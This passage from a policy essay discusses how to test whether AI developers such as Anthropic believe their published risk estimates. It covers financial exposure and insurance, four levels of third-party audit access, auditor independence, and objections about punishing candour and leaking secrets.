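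The uncapped indemnities are better evidence than the warnings, because Anthropic could lose money on them. But indemnities are informative only about the harms they cover, and software companies often use them for copyright claims. Even an uncapped indemnity is limited by what the company can pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which would cover only about 13% of a $1 trillion loss. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs it nothing extra. Financial exposure can therefore test Anthropic's beliefs about moderately large accidents much better than its beliefs about catastrophes.

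A developer could also game this test by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, or by buying cover from an insurer it owns. Brundage and colleagues add that some insurers are moving to exclude AI from ordinary policies, while others are starting to sell special cover for it. They expect insurance to work best for everyday risks from using AI and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

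### What an auditor would need to see

Several of these tests require access to the company's staff and files. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each with more access than the one before.

| Level | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of a model, some internal information, and formal statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Deliberate concealment |
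| 2, moderate (months) | Safety documents, decision records, samples of training logs and interviews across the company | Carelessness, cherry-picked tests, and gaps between policy and practice | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high (several years) | All models, training data and relevant staff, plus internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
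| 4, very high (continuous) | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit at least $1 million. Cost is hardly an obstacle for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

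Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 the authors thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Auditors therefore could not yet carry out these levels, which are designed to catch a developer that is trying to deceive them.

Testing a developer's sincerity is easier than ruling out a secret training run, which requires elaborate hardware checks. An auditor can learn whether staff believe the published risk estimate by asking them. A level 2 audit includes the decision records and interviews that a use test requires, and METR's embedded access at Anthropic might be enough for both tests.

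An auditor also needs to be free to report what it finds. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and would keep auditing separate from consulting. They want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Payment should never depend on the result, and at level 3 it should come from someone other than the developer.

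In other industries, regulators often question an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. The authors concede that this limit may be too strict for AI, because there are so few leading developers. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits. But their proposals on payment and share ownership would restrict their own industry.

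### Would the tests punish candour?

Developers could fairly object that the most open company will attract the most criticism. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people treated Hubinger's estimate as a communications blunder or a calculated attempt to market Anthropic through fear. Anthropic also let METR see its staff survey questions, and METR published a list of faults in them, which is a criticism that developers avoided if they never surveyed their staff.

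If staff polls produce bad headlines, companies will stop running them or teach employees what to say. One remedy is to test every major developer in the same way, so that a worrying result doesn't single out the company that ran a poll. A reviewer could also publish less detail, such as only whether the median staff estimate was more than ten times the published figure. The tests compare a company's public claim with its private belief, so a developer that publishes a high estimate would pass. It might still lose customers, so voluntary testing is unlikely to be enough.

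Withholding access without a good reason should also count against a developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat it this way, as financial auditors already do. This works only if outsiders know that the developer refused. In METR's pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, any developer could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information. METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

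The other main objection is that auditors could leak secrets. This concern is serious for the use test, since a list of security measures that a developer decided not to buy would help hackers. It is much less serious for a staff poll, which need not reveal how any model works. For sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, that different auditors see different parts of the company, and that leaks carry legal penalties. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar conditions.

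Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. At the time of the paper, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For the largest models, developers would still have to trust the auditors with some of their secrets.
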